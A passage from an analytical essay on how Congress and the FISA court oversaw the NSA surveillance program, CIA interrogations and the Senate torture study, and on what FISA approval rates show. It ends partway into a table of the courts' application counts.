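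Later that month, another application that relied on the program arrived. Baker refused to sign it after taking advice on his professional duties, which are stricter when a judge hears only one side. Daniel Levin, an aide to Ashcroft, took the application to Judge Claude Hilton's home and said only that the case involved a "special classified program". Hilton approved it without asking questions. Addington thought Baker should be fired for insubordination.

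The White House then agreed to brief the court's presiding judge, Royce Lamberth. Ashcroft, Hayden and Yoo described the program to him on January 31 and made clear that they were not seeking his approval. Baker recalled that Lamberth said the outcome would depend on finding five votes at the Supreme Court, but that he was "comfortable with it". Lamberth required the department to bring him every application that contained information from the program. This protected the court from unknowingly relying on that information but did not limit the program.

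His successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, read a short legal memo by Yoo but could not keep a copy. For four years the presiding judge was the only member of the court who knew about the program. The other judges learned about it from the newspapers in December 2005 and had their own briefing in January. The government never put the program's legality before the court in a case during those years, so the court never ruled on it.

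### The meeting of March 10, 2004

The most serious challenge to the program came from inside the executive branch. Jack Goldsmith took over the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003. He and a colleague, Patrick Philbin, concluded that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe everything the NSA was doing and that part of the program had no legal support. The NSA's inspector general identifies that part as the bulk collection of internet metadata. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, agreed. On March 9, 2004, while acting in place of Ashcroft, who was in the hospital, Comey refused to certify the program unless the White House changed it. Bush's current order was due to expire two days later.

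Bush told Cheney to call in the leaders of Congress, and all eight came to the Situation Room on the afternoon of March 10. The White House did not invite anyone from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, later said the meeting was meant to discuss whether Congress should change the law, not to resolve the legal dispute. But the leaders could hardly judge how urgently the law needed changing without hearing why the department thought the program broke it.

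Gonzales wrote up the meeting a few days later, on Bush's instructions. According to his notes, which the Justice Department's inspector general describes, Roberts said Comey should lose his job if he would not certify the program. Harman suggested that another branch of government, perhaps the FISA court, should have some role. Tom Daschle, the Senate minority leader, thought Congress could not pass a new law without the program becoming public. Rockefeller worried about privacy safeguards, and Pelosi about giving the president "total discretion". When Andrew Card, Bush's chief of staff, asked whether anyone had reservations, nobody objected. Cheney then said the group supported continuing the program for another 30 to 45 days while they looked for a legislative fix. A day or so after writing the rest, Gonzales added that Pelosi wanted Comey to know that everyone was comfortable.

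Gonzales told the Senate in July 2007 that the consensus was to continue the program "at least for now". Pelosi, Rockefeller and Daschle denied there had been any consensus. Pelosi's office said she had made her disagreement clear, and Rockefeller said the administration had never given members a chance to approve or disapprove the program.

Both sides had a stake in their accounts. Gonzales was writing for a president who wanted a record of support, and the three Democrats spoke up more than three years later, when it was much easier to say they had objected. The inspectors general did not interview the leaders about the meeting. But Pelosi's spokesman conceded that most of those present had favored continuing, and said that she had dissented and backed Comey's objections. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether the support was unanimous. It probably wasn't, though most of the leaders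 likely went along.

Pelosi's account also makes it likely that the leaders heard about the Justice Department's refusal. Harman recalled learning only of a "glitch" in the approval process. Yet if Gonzales's notes are right that she proposed involving the FISA court, she must have realized by then that the program was running without it.

On the evening of the meeting, Gonzales and Card took the renewal order to Ashcroft's hospital room. Gonzales later said they had wanted him to know the congressional leaders' views. Ashcroft said that he shared Comey's concerns and that Comey was now in charge. Bush renewed the program the next morning with Gonzales's certification in place of the attorney general's. Hayden, the NSA's director, decided to keep running it without the Justice Department's backing. One of his reasons was that the members he had briefed the day before were supportive, though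 they may not have meant to endorse continuing without the department.

Comey and other officials considered resigning. On March 19, Bush ordered an end to the bulk collection of internet metadata, and the NSA stopped it a week later. It resumed that July under the first of several FISA court orders for bulk collection. The congressional leaders had been briefed for two and a half years without forcing a change. Goldsmith and Philbin, who could read the legal opinions and question the people running the program, forced one within about five months of Goldsmith's arrival.

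Gonzales added to the confusion in 2007. He had earlier said that the Terrorist Surveillance Program, the administration's name for the wiretapping that Bush had publicly confirmed, had caused no serious disagreement. He defended that statement by testifying that the meeting had concerned "other intelligence activities". The next day a 2006 memo surfaced in which the Director of National Intelligence had listed the meeting as a briefing on the program (Shakir 2007). Gonzales had a point about the dispute, which was over internet metadata. But the memo used the same label for every briefing, so it does not show which members heard about which kinds of collection.

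### The legal case for telling so few

According to the Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration*, the administration argued in its defense that it had briefed the Gang of Eight more than a dozen times and that small briefings were common practice for programs of this kind. Gonzales also cited the "due regard" clause on protecting secret sources and methods.

A month after the leak, Cumming (2006) assessed the briefings for the Congressional Research Service in *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed*. From public descriptions, the NSA program looked like intelligence collection rather than covert action, so Cumming concluded that briefing only the Gang of Eight appeared inconsistent with the duty to keep the full intelligence committees informed.

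Cumming has the stronger argument on the text of the law. The "due regard" clause qualifies agency heads' duty to the committees, but it does not appear in the president's separate duty to keep them informed. In any case, the administration usually told fewer than the eight people the exception requires. Its best argument is the old custom of Gang of Four briefings, which committee leaders went along with here too, but a few leaders can't waive a right that belongs to all members of their committees.

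According to the inspectors general's full report, which the government declassified in 2015, the secrecy also made the program less effective, partly because so few working-level CIA analysts knew about it. Roll Call's *Declassified Report Questions Value of Warrantless Wiretaps* adds that many intelligence officials struggled to name an attack the program had stopped.

### Who evaded, and who acquiesced

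The committee leaders learned of the program three weeks after it began, early enough for objections to matter. The briefers evaded oversight by leaving out how weak the legal case was and how few lawyers had examined it. The leaders had some power to respond, but less than their attendance at the briefings suggests. They could complain to the president, demand the legal opinion or refuse further briefings unless a lawyer could attend. Pelosi and Rockefeller put concerns in writing, but nobody seems to have gone further.

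The charge of acquiescence is stronger after March 10, 2004, because the leaders then had good reason to know that the Justice Department would not certify the program. Roberts may have come closest to informed approval, since he had attended briefings for over a year and firmly supported the program. But he wanted Comey fired without having heard from him, so it is hard to say that he examined the question.

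The other members of Congress could not have acquiesced to the program, because they did not know about it. For more than four years, the administration kept it from most of the people legally entitled to hear about it. Most of the FISA court's judges did not know about it either, and Hilton approved an application without knowing where some of its evidence came from. The two presiding judges knew much more, but they had no case through which to rule on the program. Lamberth's remark that he was comfortable with it suggests little resistance, though he had no formal power to stop it.

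This case fits the presidential explanation better than any so far. The White House drafted the order, chose the lawyer and decided which overseers would hear about it. The NSA willingly carried out the program and interpreted the order generously on its own to justify collecting internet metadata in bulk, but Bush made the decision to tell so few people.

### The 2008 law and the phone companies

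In January 2007 the administration moved the last parts of the program under FISA court orders. This did not work well for the NSA, whose list of foreign targets for content collection fell from 11,000 to 3,000. Congress passed a temporary law that August and a permanent one, the FISA Amendments Act, in July 2008. The 2008 act gave the program's successor, Section 702, a statutory basis. Congress has since voted several times on whether to keep it.

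The act also dealt with the companies that had helped. The NSA had sent them 147 letters asking for assistance, and the early ones stated that the president had authorized it and the attorney general considered it lawful. One company asked for a legal ruling from the attorney general before continuing, and another declined to take part because of the liability. After the leak, customers sued AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth for $200 billion.

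Under the act, a court had to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written request describing the program as authorized by the president and "determined to be lawful". Because the act did not specify who had to make that determination, it also covered the weeks after March 11, 2004, when the NSA told the companies by letter that the White House counsel, not the attorney general, had approved the program. A federal judge dismissed the main suits on this basis in 2009.

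There is a reasonable case for the immunity, because the companies had acted on written assurances during an emergency and could not check a classified legal opinion. But the lawsuits were one of the few ways to get a public ruling on whether the program had been legal. Rockefeller, who had told Cheney in 2003 that he could not endorse the program, supported immunity. In the House, Pelosi held up the Senate's bill for a time, and Harman had opposed immunity unless the administration first fully disclosed what the companies had done. The final act ordered the inspectors general to investigate the program. They published their unclassified report on July 10, 2009, exactly a year after Bush signed the immunity into law.

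## Inaccurate briefings about the CIA interrogation program

The NSA's briefers misled congressional leaders mostly by leaving things out. CIA officers who briefed Congress on how they interrogated terrorism suspects also made untrue statements. A list of who attended which briefing is therefore weaker evidence of whether Congress acquiesced to the interrogation program than it was for the surveillance program.

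On September 17, 2001, President Bush signed a covert action order that let the CIA capture and detain people who posed a serious threat to Americans. The order did not mention interrogation. The CIA took its first prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, in late March 2002. On August 1, Justice Department lawyers approved questioning him with ten harsh methods that the CIA called "enhanced interrogation techniques". Interrogators could slam him against a wall, keep him awake for days, or waterboard him, pouring water over his covered face so that he felt he was drowning. They waterboarded him at least 83 times that August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leaders were told of CIA's methods*. Before the program ended in 2009, the CIA held at least 119 people and used the techniques on at least 39 of them.

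The covert action law required notice to at least the Gang of Eight, but the CIA at first told only the leaders of the two intelligence committees about the interrogation techniques. According to its own records, it told no party leader until October 2005.

### The CIA's list of 40 briefings

In May 2009, as Democrats were condemning the program, the Obama administration released a CIA chart, *Member Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques (EITs)*, which lists 40 briefings and hearings. Critics of the Democrats took it as proof that Congress had gone along with the program. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, made a similar case from other CIA records in *CIA Docs Obtained by JW in 2010 Show Congress Approved*, arguing that the agency had briefed at least 68 members of Congress between 2001 and 2007.

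These totals are misleading. Only 18 of the chart's 40 entries date from before September 6, 2006, when the CIA first described the techniques to the full committees, and those 18 cover 13 legislators. Judicial Watch also cites a briefing on Abu Zubaydah's interrogation from April 2002, more than three months before the Justice Department approved the techniques. The briefings that spring gave the Senate committee no indication that the CIA was considering coercion.

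Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, warned Congress when he sent the chart that it relied on old memos and on notes of what people remembered, and that the committees would have to decide whether it was accurate. The table compares some of the chart's entries with what the participants said and with what the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) found in the CIA's files.

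| Briefing | CIA chart | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| September 4, 2002: Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi | Covered techniques already used on Abu Zubaydah | Goss says the leaders understood what the CIA was doing; Pelosi says she heard only about possible future use |
| September 27, 2002: Bob Graham and Richard Shelby | Same description | Graham says nobody mentioned waterboarding; the only record is a one-paragraph memo that the briefing took place |
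| February 4, 2003: Pat Roberts and Jay Rockefeller | Covered waterboarding and other techniques in "considerable detail" | Rockefeller was absent; a note on the chart mentions a later briefing for him |
| September 4, 2003: Roberts and Rockefeller | Slides compared harsh and ordinary techniques | The CIA's talking points survive, but no record from the time shows that the briefing happened |
| March 8, 2005: leaders of both committees | Goss attended for the House committee | Goss had left Congress in 2004 and was running the CIA |
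| September 6, 2006: full Senate committee | Gave "significant details" | The CIA's director listed the techniques but did not describe them |

### What the leaders heard in 2002

The CIA briefed Goss and Pelosi, who led the House intelligence committee, a month after it began using the techniques. Congress had been in recess in August, which explains some of the delay. But the CIA had considered briefing the Senate committee at the start of that month and decided not to.

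Goss wrote in April 2009 that the committee leaders "understood what the CIA was doing" and gave it bipartisan support and money. Pelosi replied in *Pelosi Statement on Congressional Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques* (2009) that she was told only about techniques the administration "was considering using in the future" and was assured that lawyers thought them legal. Jose Rodriguez, a CIA officer who briefed the leaders, said in 2014 that he had described every approved technique to Pelosi and that she "never objected", according to The Washington Times (2014).

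In the PolitiFact fact-check *CIA documents say Speaker Pelosi was told about enhanced interrogation techniques*, Farley (2009) sided with the chart and rated Pelosi's denial false. The evidence looks more evenly balanced. In February 2003 the CIA's general counsel reminded another legislator that the leaders had heard the previous September that the techniques were lawful "in the appropriate circumstances". That wording fits a briefing about something the CIA might do. Even Goss's statement that members knew the techniques "were to actually be employed" could also refer to the future. Emptywheel's *WaPo Doubles Down on Conflict over Truth* (2009) points out that he was probably describing all the briefings he had attended, not just this one.

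The CIA's record of the meeting is also unreliable, because a CIA lawyer edited it. Two days after the briefing, he deleted from the draft memo a sentence saying that the House committee's attendees "also questioned the legality of these techniques if other countries would use them". Rodriguez, who had received a blind copy, replied "short and sweet". Emptywheel's *Jose Rodriguez & CIA Lawyer Removed Sentence About Torture Illegality* (2014) adds that the day before the edit, officials at headquarters discussed destroying the videotapes of Abu Zubaydah's interrogations. The deleted sentence does not identify who raised the question, and asking about other countries is milder than objecting. Still, the sentence makes it hard to believe that the attendees simply approved.

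Pelosi's position also has a weakness. She later acknowledged that an aide had told her in February 2003 that the CIA was using the techniques. By then she was leading the House Democrats and no longer on the committee, and she left the response to Jane Harman, her successor there.

Graham, the Florida Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, has the best-documented complaint. In 2009 he asked the CIA when it had briefed him, and it gave him four dates. He checked his schedule and notes and found that no briefing had taken place on three of those dates, and the CIA eventually agreed, according to Leopold (2009). Graham and Shelby, the committee's senior Republican, remembered the remaining briefing very differently, so it is unclear how much either man learned from it.

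In late November 2002, Graham asked for the committee to make its own assessment of the interrogations. CIA officials emailed one another about a "strategy" for limiting what they told him and about how to "get off the hook on the cheap". They knew he would leave the committee in January and delayed their next update for its leaders until he had gone. They also refused to let the committee's staff learn about the program. This is the clearest case of evasion in the affair, because the officials wrote down what they were doing.

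For 2002, the answers to the four questions mostly point to evasion. Four legislators learned of the techniques, all after the CIA had started using them. Their briefings were incomplete and may have misled them about whether the interrogations had begun. They faced much the same restrictions as in the NSA briefings, and the one who tried to look further was deliberately delayed. If Goss's account is right, he knew more than Pelosi did, but no public evidence shows that he examined the program before supporting it.

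### Roberts, Harman and Rockefeller

The CIA briefed Roberts, who had succeeded Graham as chairman, on February 4, 2003. The agency's memo of the meeting, quoted in Emptywheel's *Did the White House Review CIA's Records on Congressional Briefings?* (2010), records that he named "10 reasons right off" why Congress should not oversee the interrogations. A CIA official discouraged Graham's proposed assessment, and Roberts dropped it at once, according to Emptywheel's *Senator Bob Graham* (2010). The memo also records that Roberts agreed to the destruction of the tapes, though he later disputed this. The CIA wrote the only account of the meeting, so it warrants some caution, but Roberts's later conduct fits it fairly well.

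Roberts acquiesced to the methods, since he heard how the CIA used waterboarding and chose not to look further. But the CIA misled him about whether they worked. Officers told him that Abu Zubaydah and another prisoner had known of ongoing terrorist operations and that harsh techniques were important in getting them to reveal this. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that neither man had provided usable intelligence on ongoing plots, and that both had given significant information before the CIA used the techniques.

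The next day, Goss and Harman heard that the CIA planned to destroy the tapes once its inspector general had finished a report. Harman wrote to the CIA's general counsel, warning that this was a bad idea and asking whether the president had approved the techniques. The general counsel repeated that lawyers considered the techniques legal but did not say whether Bush had approved them. Her letter seems to be the only written objection from a briefed legislator in those first two years, and it had little effect. The CIA destroyed the tapes on November 9, 2005, the day after the Senate rejected a proposal for an independent commission on the treatment of detainees. One CIA lawyer had warned that such commissions tend to demand a very broad range of documents and might ask for the tapes.

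Rockefeller, the Senate Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, took longer to object but pushed harder. In additional views published with the committee's study, he complained that the CIA had rejected his questions and that the briefings were a "box checking exercise", meant to let the administration claim it had informed Congress. In February 2005 he began seeking a full committee investigation. The following month, a CIA official wrote that Rockefeller was "convinced that we're hiding stuff from him", and that the agency had planned a detailed briefing to "shut Rockefeller up".

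The committee was due to vote on his proposal in April. Roberts arranged for the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, to brief members first. According to Helgerson, Roberts told him privately that he knew how the vote would go, but added, "I want the minority to go away knowing this is in good hands." The committee did not approve the investigation.

That decision is strong evidence of acquiescence by the majority. The committee had the power to investigate, and its members had seen press reports about secret CIA prisons, so they could have insisted on learning more. But the CIA also made sure that they knew very little. Most members still had not been briefed on the techniques. They had asked for the Justice Department's legal opinions in May 2004 and did not get even limited access until June 2008, when the CIA no longer held any prisoners.

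### The full committees in September 2006

On September 6, 2006, a few hours before Bush publicly acknowledged the program, Hayden, by then the CIA's director, briefed the full Senate committee on the techniques for the first time. The House committee heard about them the same day. Of the 119 known prisoners, 117 had already entered CIA custody. Hayden would not tell the senators where the prisons were. Only two members of the committee's staff could attend, and when Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, asked Hayden whether he had recommended this limit, Hayden said he had.

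Goss had misled the same committee in March, when he was the CIA's director. He testified that the interrogations were "not a brutality" but "more of an art or a science that is refined", and suggested that a family photograph could be enough to make a prisoner talk. Yet according to the CIA's chart, in July 2004, as House chairman, he had attended a briefing that specifically covered waterboarding.

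Some members objected almost as soon as they learned the details. John McCain, who was not on the committee but had his own briefing, told CIA officials on September 11 that waterboarding and sleep deprivation were torture. Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat on the committee, wrote to Hayden on September 27 that she could not understand why the CIA needed the program.

The next day the Senate passed the Military Commissions Act, which left the president much of the responsibility for interpreting the Geneva Conventions' rules on the treatment of prisoners. In July 2007, the Justice Department relied partly on that vote when it approved six techniques. The CIA had falsely told the department's lawyers that none of the members it briefed had called for the program to end or thought the techniques inappropriate. This helped the lawyers argue that Congress had endorsed the program. Hayden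 had used the briefings similarly that March, when he told European ambassadors that every member of both committees was "fully briefed" and that "This is America's program".

The briefings remained inaccurate. In April 2007 Hayden testified at length to the Senate committee, with most of its staff present for the first time. The committee later listed 17 subjects on which he had given it wrong information, including threats against prisoners' families, the denial of medical care, and injuries and deaths. In February 2008 he testified publicly that the CIA had held fewer than 100 people.

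Even so, Congress tried to stop the program. In December 2007, negotiators from both chambers agreed on a bill that would limit the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual, and both chambers had passed it by February 2008. Bush vetoed the bill on March 8, citing the CIA's claims about plots it had foiled, and the House failed to override the veto. The CIA later told the committee that the vetoed bill "has had no impact" on its policies.

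The answer for 2006 differs from the one for 2002. The full committees learned of the techniques four years late, and the account they received was still wrong in important ways. But they knew enough to object and could do so lawfully. Within about 15 months they voted for a ban, which the president blocked, so the charge of acquiescence does not fit the committees very well in this period. It fits the wider Senate somewhat better, because the Senate passed the Military Commissions Act three weeks after the president revealed the program.

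### How much the White House directed

The presidential explanation is weaker here than for the NSA program. According to CIA records, no CIA officer briefed Bush on the specific techniques until April 2006. The committee also found that the agency had repeatedly given the White House false information about how the program worked and what it achieved.

But the White House also seems to have chosen not to know some things. In 2002 the CIA drafted talking points for briefing Bush, and someone removed the description of waterboarding after comments from Gonzales, the White House counsel. The National Security Council's lawyer then reported that there would be no briefing. Roll Call's *CIA Report Leaves Open Questions About White House Knowledge* notes the CIA's defense that the White House made this decision, and that Bush has written that he knew what the agency was doing. The White House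 also told the CIA not to brief the secretaries of state and defense on the details until September 2003. According to one internal email, the White House feared that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, would "blow his stack".

In October and November 2005, Vice President Cheney's office directed the CIA to brief selected Republican senators on the program, to influence negotiations over a bill on the treatment of detainees. These senators were not on the intelligence committee, most of whose members had not yet had such a briefing. The White House helped limit the number of legislators who were briefed. But CIA officials appear to have planned on their own to evade oversight by waiting for Graham to leave and by quieting Rockefeller with a briefing, since there is no known order to do either.

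### The Senate study and its critics

The destruction of the tapes eventually led to the investigation that Rockefeller had failed to get. After *The New York Times* revealed the destruction in December 2007, the CIA claimed to have told the Senate committee about it at a hearing in November 2006. The committee checked its transcript and found that CIA witnesses had testified that the agency did not videotape interrogations, without mentioning that it once did. Hayden then offered the committee written cables describing the interrogations, calling them "a more than adequate representation" of the tapes. What the staff read in the cables led the committee to vote 14 to 1 in March 2009 for a much larger inquiry.

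A small team led by Daniel Jones, a committee investigator, worked through more than six million pages of CIA documents. The agency insisted that they work in a building it leased, not in the committee's offices. The committee approved their report of more than 6,700 pages in December 2012 and published a summary of about 500 pages two years later. In *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study*, Feinstein (2014) presented the summary to the Senate as the product of five and a half years' work.

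The committee concluded that the CIA had "actively avoided or impeded" congressional oversight and had given false information to the Justice Department and its own inspector general. The committee also examined 20 of the successes the CIA most often credited to the techniques and found every claim fundamentally wrong. In some cases the information had come from other sources, and in others the prisoner had given it before the CIA used the techniques on him.

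In its June 2013 written response, the CIA denied deliberately misrepresenting the program or resisting oversight. It conceded that officers had sometimes made statements that were "inaccurate, imprecise, or fell short", and said it could not "vouch for every individual statement", a line quoted in The Black Vault's *CIA Reprocesses Detention Program Record Under FOIA*. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2014), the agency admitted that Hayden's 2007 testimony "contained some inaccuracies" and that it should have prepared him better, but insisted that neither he nor the agency had meant to mislead anyone.

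The CIA also argued that the charge of misrepresentation depended heavily on the committee's view that the techniques had produced no unique intelligence. If the committee was wrong about that, some of the statements it called false were true. This is a reasonable point about the claims that the program saved lives, which the two sides still dispute. But it has no bearing on how many people the CIA held, what its witnesses testified about videotapes, or why its officials put off Graham.

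Six Republicans on the committee, including Chambliss and Burr, dissented in *Minority Views*. They agreed with the CIA on the main points and accused the Democrats of a flawed and biased review. One of their central complaints was that the staff had not interviewed any CIA officials. The attorney general had widened a criminal inquiry into the interrogations in August 2009, and the CIA would not compel employees to talk while they might face charges. The staff relied instead on earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general.

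The lack of interviews is a weakness, because briefers might have explained what they meant by a misleading phrase, and no document fully records an oral briefing. But it affects the findings about intent more than those about accuracy, which rest on comparing the CIA's statements with its own files. Even on intent, it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the emails about Graham and Rockefeller. Stephen Preston, who had been the CIA's top lawyer, also told Senator Mark Udall of Colorado in writing that the agency had given the committee "inaccurate information" about aspects of the program.

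### The search of the committee's computers

The staff read the files on a computer network the CIA had set up for the study. The agency had agreed not to enter the Senate's side of the network except to provide minor technical help. The staff found an internal review from Panetta's time as director that supported many of their conclusions, including some the CIA was now disputing. They took a copy of part of the review to their own offices. In December 2013 Udall mentioned the review at a public hearing.

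That reference alarmed the CIA, according to *A constitutional crisis* (Ackerman, 2016). At least five officials secretly entered the committee's side of the network to find out how the staff had obtained the document. The CIA's acting general counsel then asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime. He had been a lawyer for the interrogation program, and his name appeared more than 1,600 times in the study.

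Feinstein, who by then chaired the committee, had tried to settle the matter privately. In a Senate floor speech on March 11, 2014, she described the search, suggested that it had violated the separation of powers, and called the criminal referral a possible attempt to intimidate her staff. AP's *Grim-faced Feinstein lays out CIA case to Senate* said the speech revealed a dramatic deterioration in her relations with the agency. CIA Director John Brennan denied that the agency had hacked into the committee's computers.

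The CIA's inspector general largely vindicated her in July. He found that five employees, two lawyers and three computer staff, had improperly accessed the committee's files or arranged for others to do so. The computer staff had not been candid with his investigators. He also found that the referral against the committee's staff rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologized to Feinstein and to Saxby Chambliss, the committee's senior Republican.

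The Justice Department declined to investigate either the CIA or the committee's staff. In January 2015 a review board that Brennan had appointed recommended that the CIA discipline no one. The Justice Department had already closed its inquiries into the tapes and the treatment of prisoners without charging anyone.

In 2014 the committee was in almost the opposite position from 2002. It knew what the CIA had done because its staff had read the agency's files, and it pursued the matter over the CIA's objections, so the charge of acquiescence does not apply to it. The CIA still tried to interfere, but by then its own inspector general and a public speech could expose the attempt.

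The committee's power to act on what it knew was more limited. It could not prosecute anyone, and after voting to publish the summary, it negotiated with the executive branch for eight months over what the public could read. It was also examining a program that President Obama had already ended by executive order in January 2009. But its work helped lead Congress to pass a law in 2015 limiting every agency to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual, much like the ban that Bush had vetoed. A later president could no longer lift the restriction alone.

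The committee's willingness to scrutinize the program also depended on its chair. It had refused to investigate under Roberts but produced the most thorough inquiry in its history under Feinstein. Richard Burr, one of the six dissenters, became chairman in January 2015 and asked the executive branch to return its copies of the full study. Officials had apparently still not read their copies by the end of that year, according to The Intercept's *One Year After the Senate Torture Report, No One's Read It* (2015).

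## How the FISA court decides, and what its approval rate shows

Unlike the CIA's interrogators, an agency that wants to wiretap a suspected spy inside the United States normally needs a FISA court judge's approval. Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, counted 33,900 requests from 1979 to 2012 and 11 denials, an approval rate of 99.97 percent. Many critics have concluded that the court is a rubber stamp. This charge of acquiescence is fairly serious because a judge, unlike a briefed committee leader, has the power to refuse.

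### The judges and the standard they apply

The Chief Justice of the United States picks the court's 11 judges from the federal district courts. They serve for up to seven years and take week-long turns on duty in Washington. Three more judges, also chosen by the Chief Justice, form a court of review that hears appeals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)*.

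To approve surveillance of an individual, a judge must find probable cause, which means reasonable grounds for belief, well short of proof. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, the government has to show that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target is using, or about to use, the phone, account or place the agency wants to watch.

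A foreigner can qualify as a surveillance target just by working for a foreign government. The test is stricter for citizens and permanent residents, who must be knowingly involved in something like espionage, sabotage or terrorism for a foreign power. Chin points out in *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* that these activities are all crimes that could justify an ordinary police wiretap. The case against a citizen or permanent resident also cannot rest only on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects.

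### From draft to order

The fullest public account of the procedure comes from Reggie Walton, the presiding judge in 2013. Walton (2013), in *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, enclosed an earlier letter that takes Congress through it. With a few details from Chin, an ordinary application goes like this:

1. An agency assembles the facts about its target. At the FBI, agents must keep a file with a supporting document for every factual claim.
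2. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division turn the facts into an application.
3. At least seven days before it wants a ruling, except in emergencies, the department sends the court a near-final draft that senior officials have not yet signed.
4. One of the court's staff lawyers checks the draft against the law, questions the department over a secure phone line, and writes an analysis for the duty judge that points out any weaknesses.
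5. The judge reads both and forms a preliminary view. The staff lawyer then tells the department whether the judge is inclined to approve, wants conditions or more facts, or plans to hold a hearing.
6. The department can add facts, narrow its request, ask for a hearing to argue against a condition, press on unchanged or drop the application.
7. The judge rules on the signed final version, and may shorten the surveillance, rewrite the order or require the agency to report back. A denial needs written reasons.

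If there is a hearing, the department's lawyer attends with a witness from the agency. Nobody appears for the target, who does not know about the case.

The yearly review of Section 702 takes longer. The judge examines the government's rules for choosing targets and for handling Americans' messages, but does not approve individual targets. Several staff lawyers study the government's draft about a month before the final version arrives, and the judge must explain the decision in a written opinion. If the rules fall short, the government has to correct them within 30 days or stop the collection.

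In an ordinary case, the judge often effectively decides at the fifth step, before there is a final application. The attorney general's annual statistics, which produced the 99.97 percent approval rate, counted only final applications, so they left out drafts that the department abandoned after a judge's warning.

### What Walton counted

In the summer of 2013 the court began to track how often its review led to changes. Walton told the senators that from July through September, 24.4 percent of the matters submitted "ultimately involved substantive changes" as a result of the court's questions or actions, not counting corrections of typing errors.

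The count covers only three months, starting a few weeks after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the agency's mass surveillance and brought the court more criticism than usual. Walton had "every reason to believe" the period was typical, but he conceded that the exchanges were mostly informal. He also conceded that it could be a judgment call whether a change was substantial or whether the court alone had caused it, and the court was making that call about its own work.

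The figure also combines two different kinds of change. A judge who halves the length of a wiretap restrains the agency. But a judge may instead ask for another page of evidence and then approve the same wiretap, which checks the agency's work without reducing the surveillance. Walton's number is good evidence that somebody at the court reads the applications, but much weaker evidence of how strict the judges are.

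Much depends on the staff lawyers, whose job is to find gaps in an application but not to argue the target's side. Chin interviewed two former judges, three former senior government lawyers and six of the outside advisers who have worked with the court. One of the judges called the staff "keepers of institutional memory" and said they often knew the law better than the judges did. One outside adviser also praised them, but another criticized a process in which the same people use the same forms "with no fresh eyes".

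### How a strict court could approve nearly everything

Clarke argues that the approval rate alone is almost no evidence of how strict the court is. Applications take time and put reputations at risk, and lawyers who appear before the same judges year after year don't want to bring losing cases. After 33,900 requests, they have a good idea of what will pass, and when they are unsure, they can learn from the judge's preliminary view. So they file the cases that will succeed and fix or drop the rest.

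Suppose the agencies want to wiretap 1,000 people in a year. The evidence is strong for 300 of them, moderate for another 300, and weak for the remaining 400. Foreign agents make up 80 percent of the strong group, 50 percent of the moderate group, and 20 percent of the weak group.

Suppose the Justice Department has 1,000 possible surveillance applications. If the court approves only strong cases, the department files the 300 it expects to succeed, misjudges three and gets 297 orders. If the court approves weak cases too, the department files all 1,000, misjudges ten and gets 990 orders. The approval rate is 99 percent in both cases, but the lenient court allows more than three times as much surveillance.

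Other data would distinguish the strict court from the lenient one. About 80 percent of the wiretaps approved by the strict court would confirm the agency's suspicion, compared with about 47 percent under the lenient court. The agencies' files would show how many cases their lawyers turned away, and why. Independent reviewers could read a random sample of approved applications and grade the evidence. The published statistics include none of this. They give the number of applications, but that is hard to interpret without knowing how many people the agencies wanted to watch.

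The same problem affects Walton's 24.4 percent. A strict and completely predictable court will change few drafts because those that reach it will already be in good shape, while a lenient court that receives careless drafts might change many. A high rate of changes therefore shows that the judges are working, but not whether they are strict or lenient.

Clarke's argument therefore undermines the approval rate that critics often cite, but he doesn't claim that it vindicates the court. He thinks critics should look at the substance of what the judges approve.

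### The comparison with criminal wiretaps

Other one-sided proceedings also have lopsided results, as they should if Clarke is right. Judges approved 99.93 percent of the 50,419 wiretaps that state and federal investigators requested in criminal cases between 1968 and 2012. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests to search without telling the target until later. Walton made a similar comparison, noting that only five of 13,593 criminal wiretap requests failed from 2008 through 2012.

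These numbers also weaken two popular explanations of the FISA court's record. One is that its judges defer to the security agencies because Republican presidents appointed most of them to the federal bench. But criminal wiretap applications go to judges of all political backgrounds, who approve them at almost the same rate. The other explanation, from former FISA judge James Carr, is that FISA's standard of proof is low. Clarke replies that approval rates should then drop where the government has more to prove, and they don't.

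Criminal wiretaps might also get too little scrutiny, but prosecutors tend to use the recordings at trial, where a defense lawyer can challenge the warrant and ask the judge to throw out the evidence. Few FISA orders ever face a challenge from an opposing lawyer. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) records that the government gave notice of plans to use certain FISA evidence in six criminal proceedings in 2025 and two in 2024. As of 2021, according to Chin, even defendants who got such notice had never been able to make the government hand over the documents behind the application.

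The prospect of a challenge also affects how carefully lawyers work. Andrew Weissmann, a former general counsel of the FBI, told Chin that lawyers in criminal cases learn to put everything they tell the judge in writing, and that he was confident this did not happen in the FISA process. The court's 99.9 percent approval rate is more worrying because almost nobody will get to contest its decisions.

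### What the newer statistics add

Since 2015 the law has required the courts to publish their own figures, which count as denials any drafts that the government gave up after learning that a judge would not grant them as proposed. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that it filed 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2025, of which the court denied none and modified eight. But the courts' count, which the department printed in the same report, shows that judges granted only 61 percent of that year's proposals unchanged. The 2024 column comes from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts and covers the same types of request.

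| Courts' count | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed applications | 308 (one still pending at year's end) | 257 |
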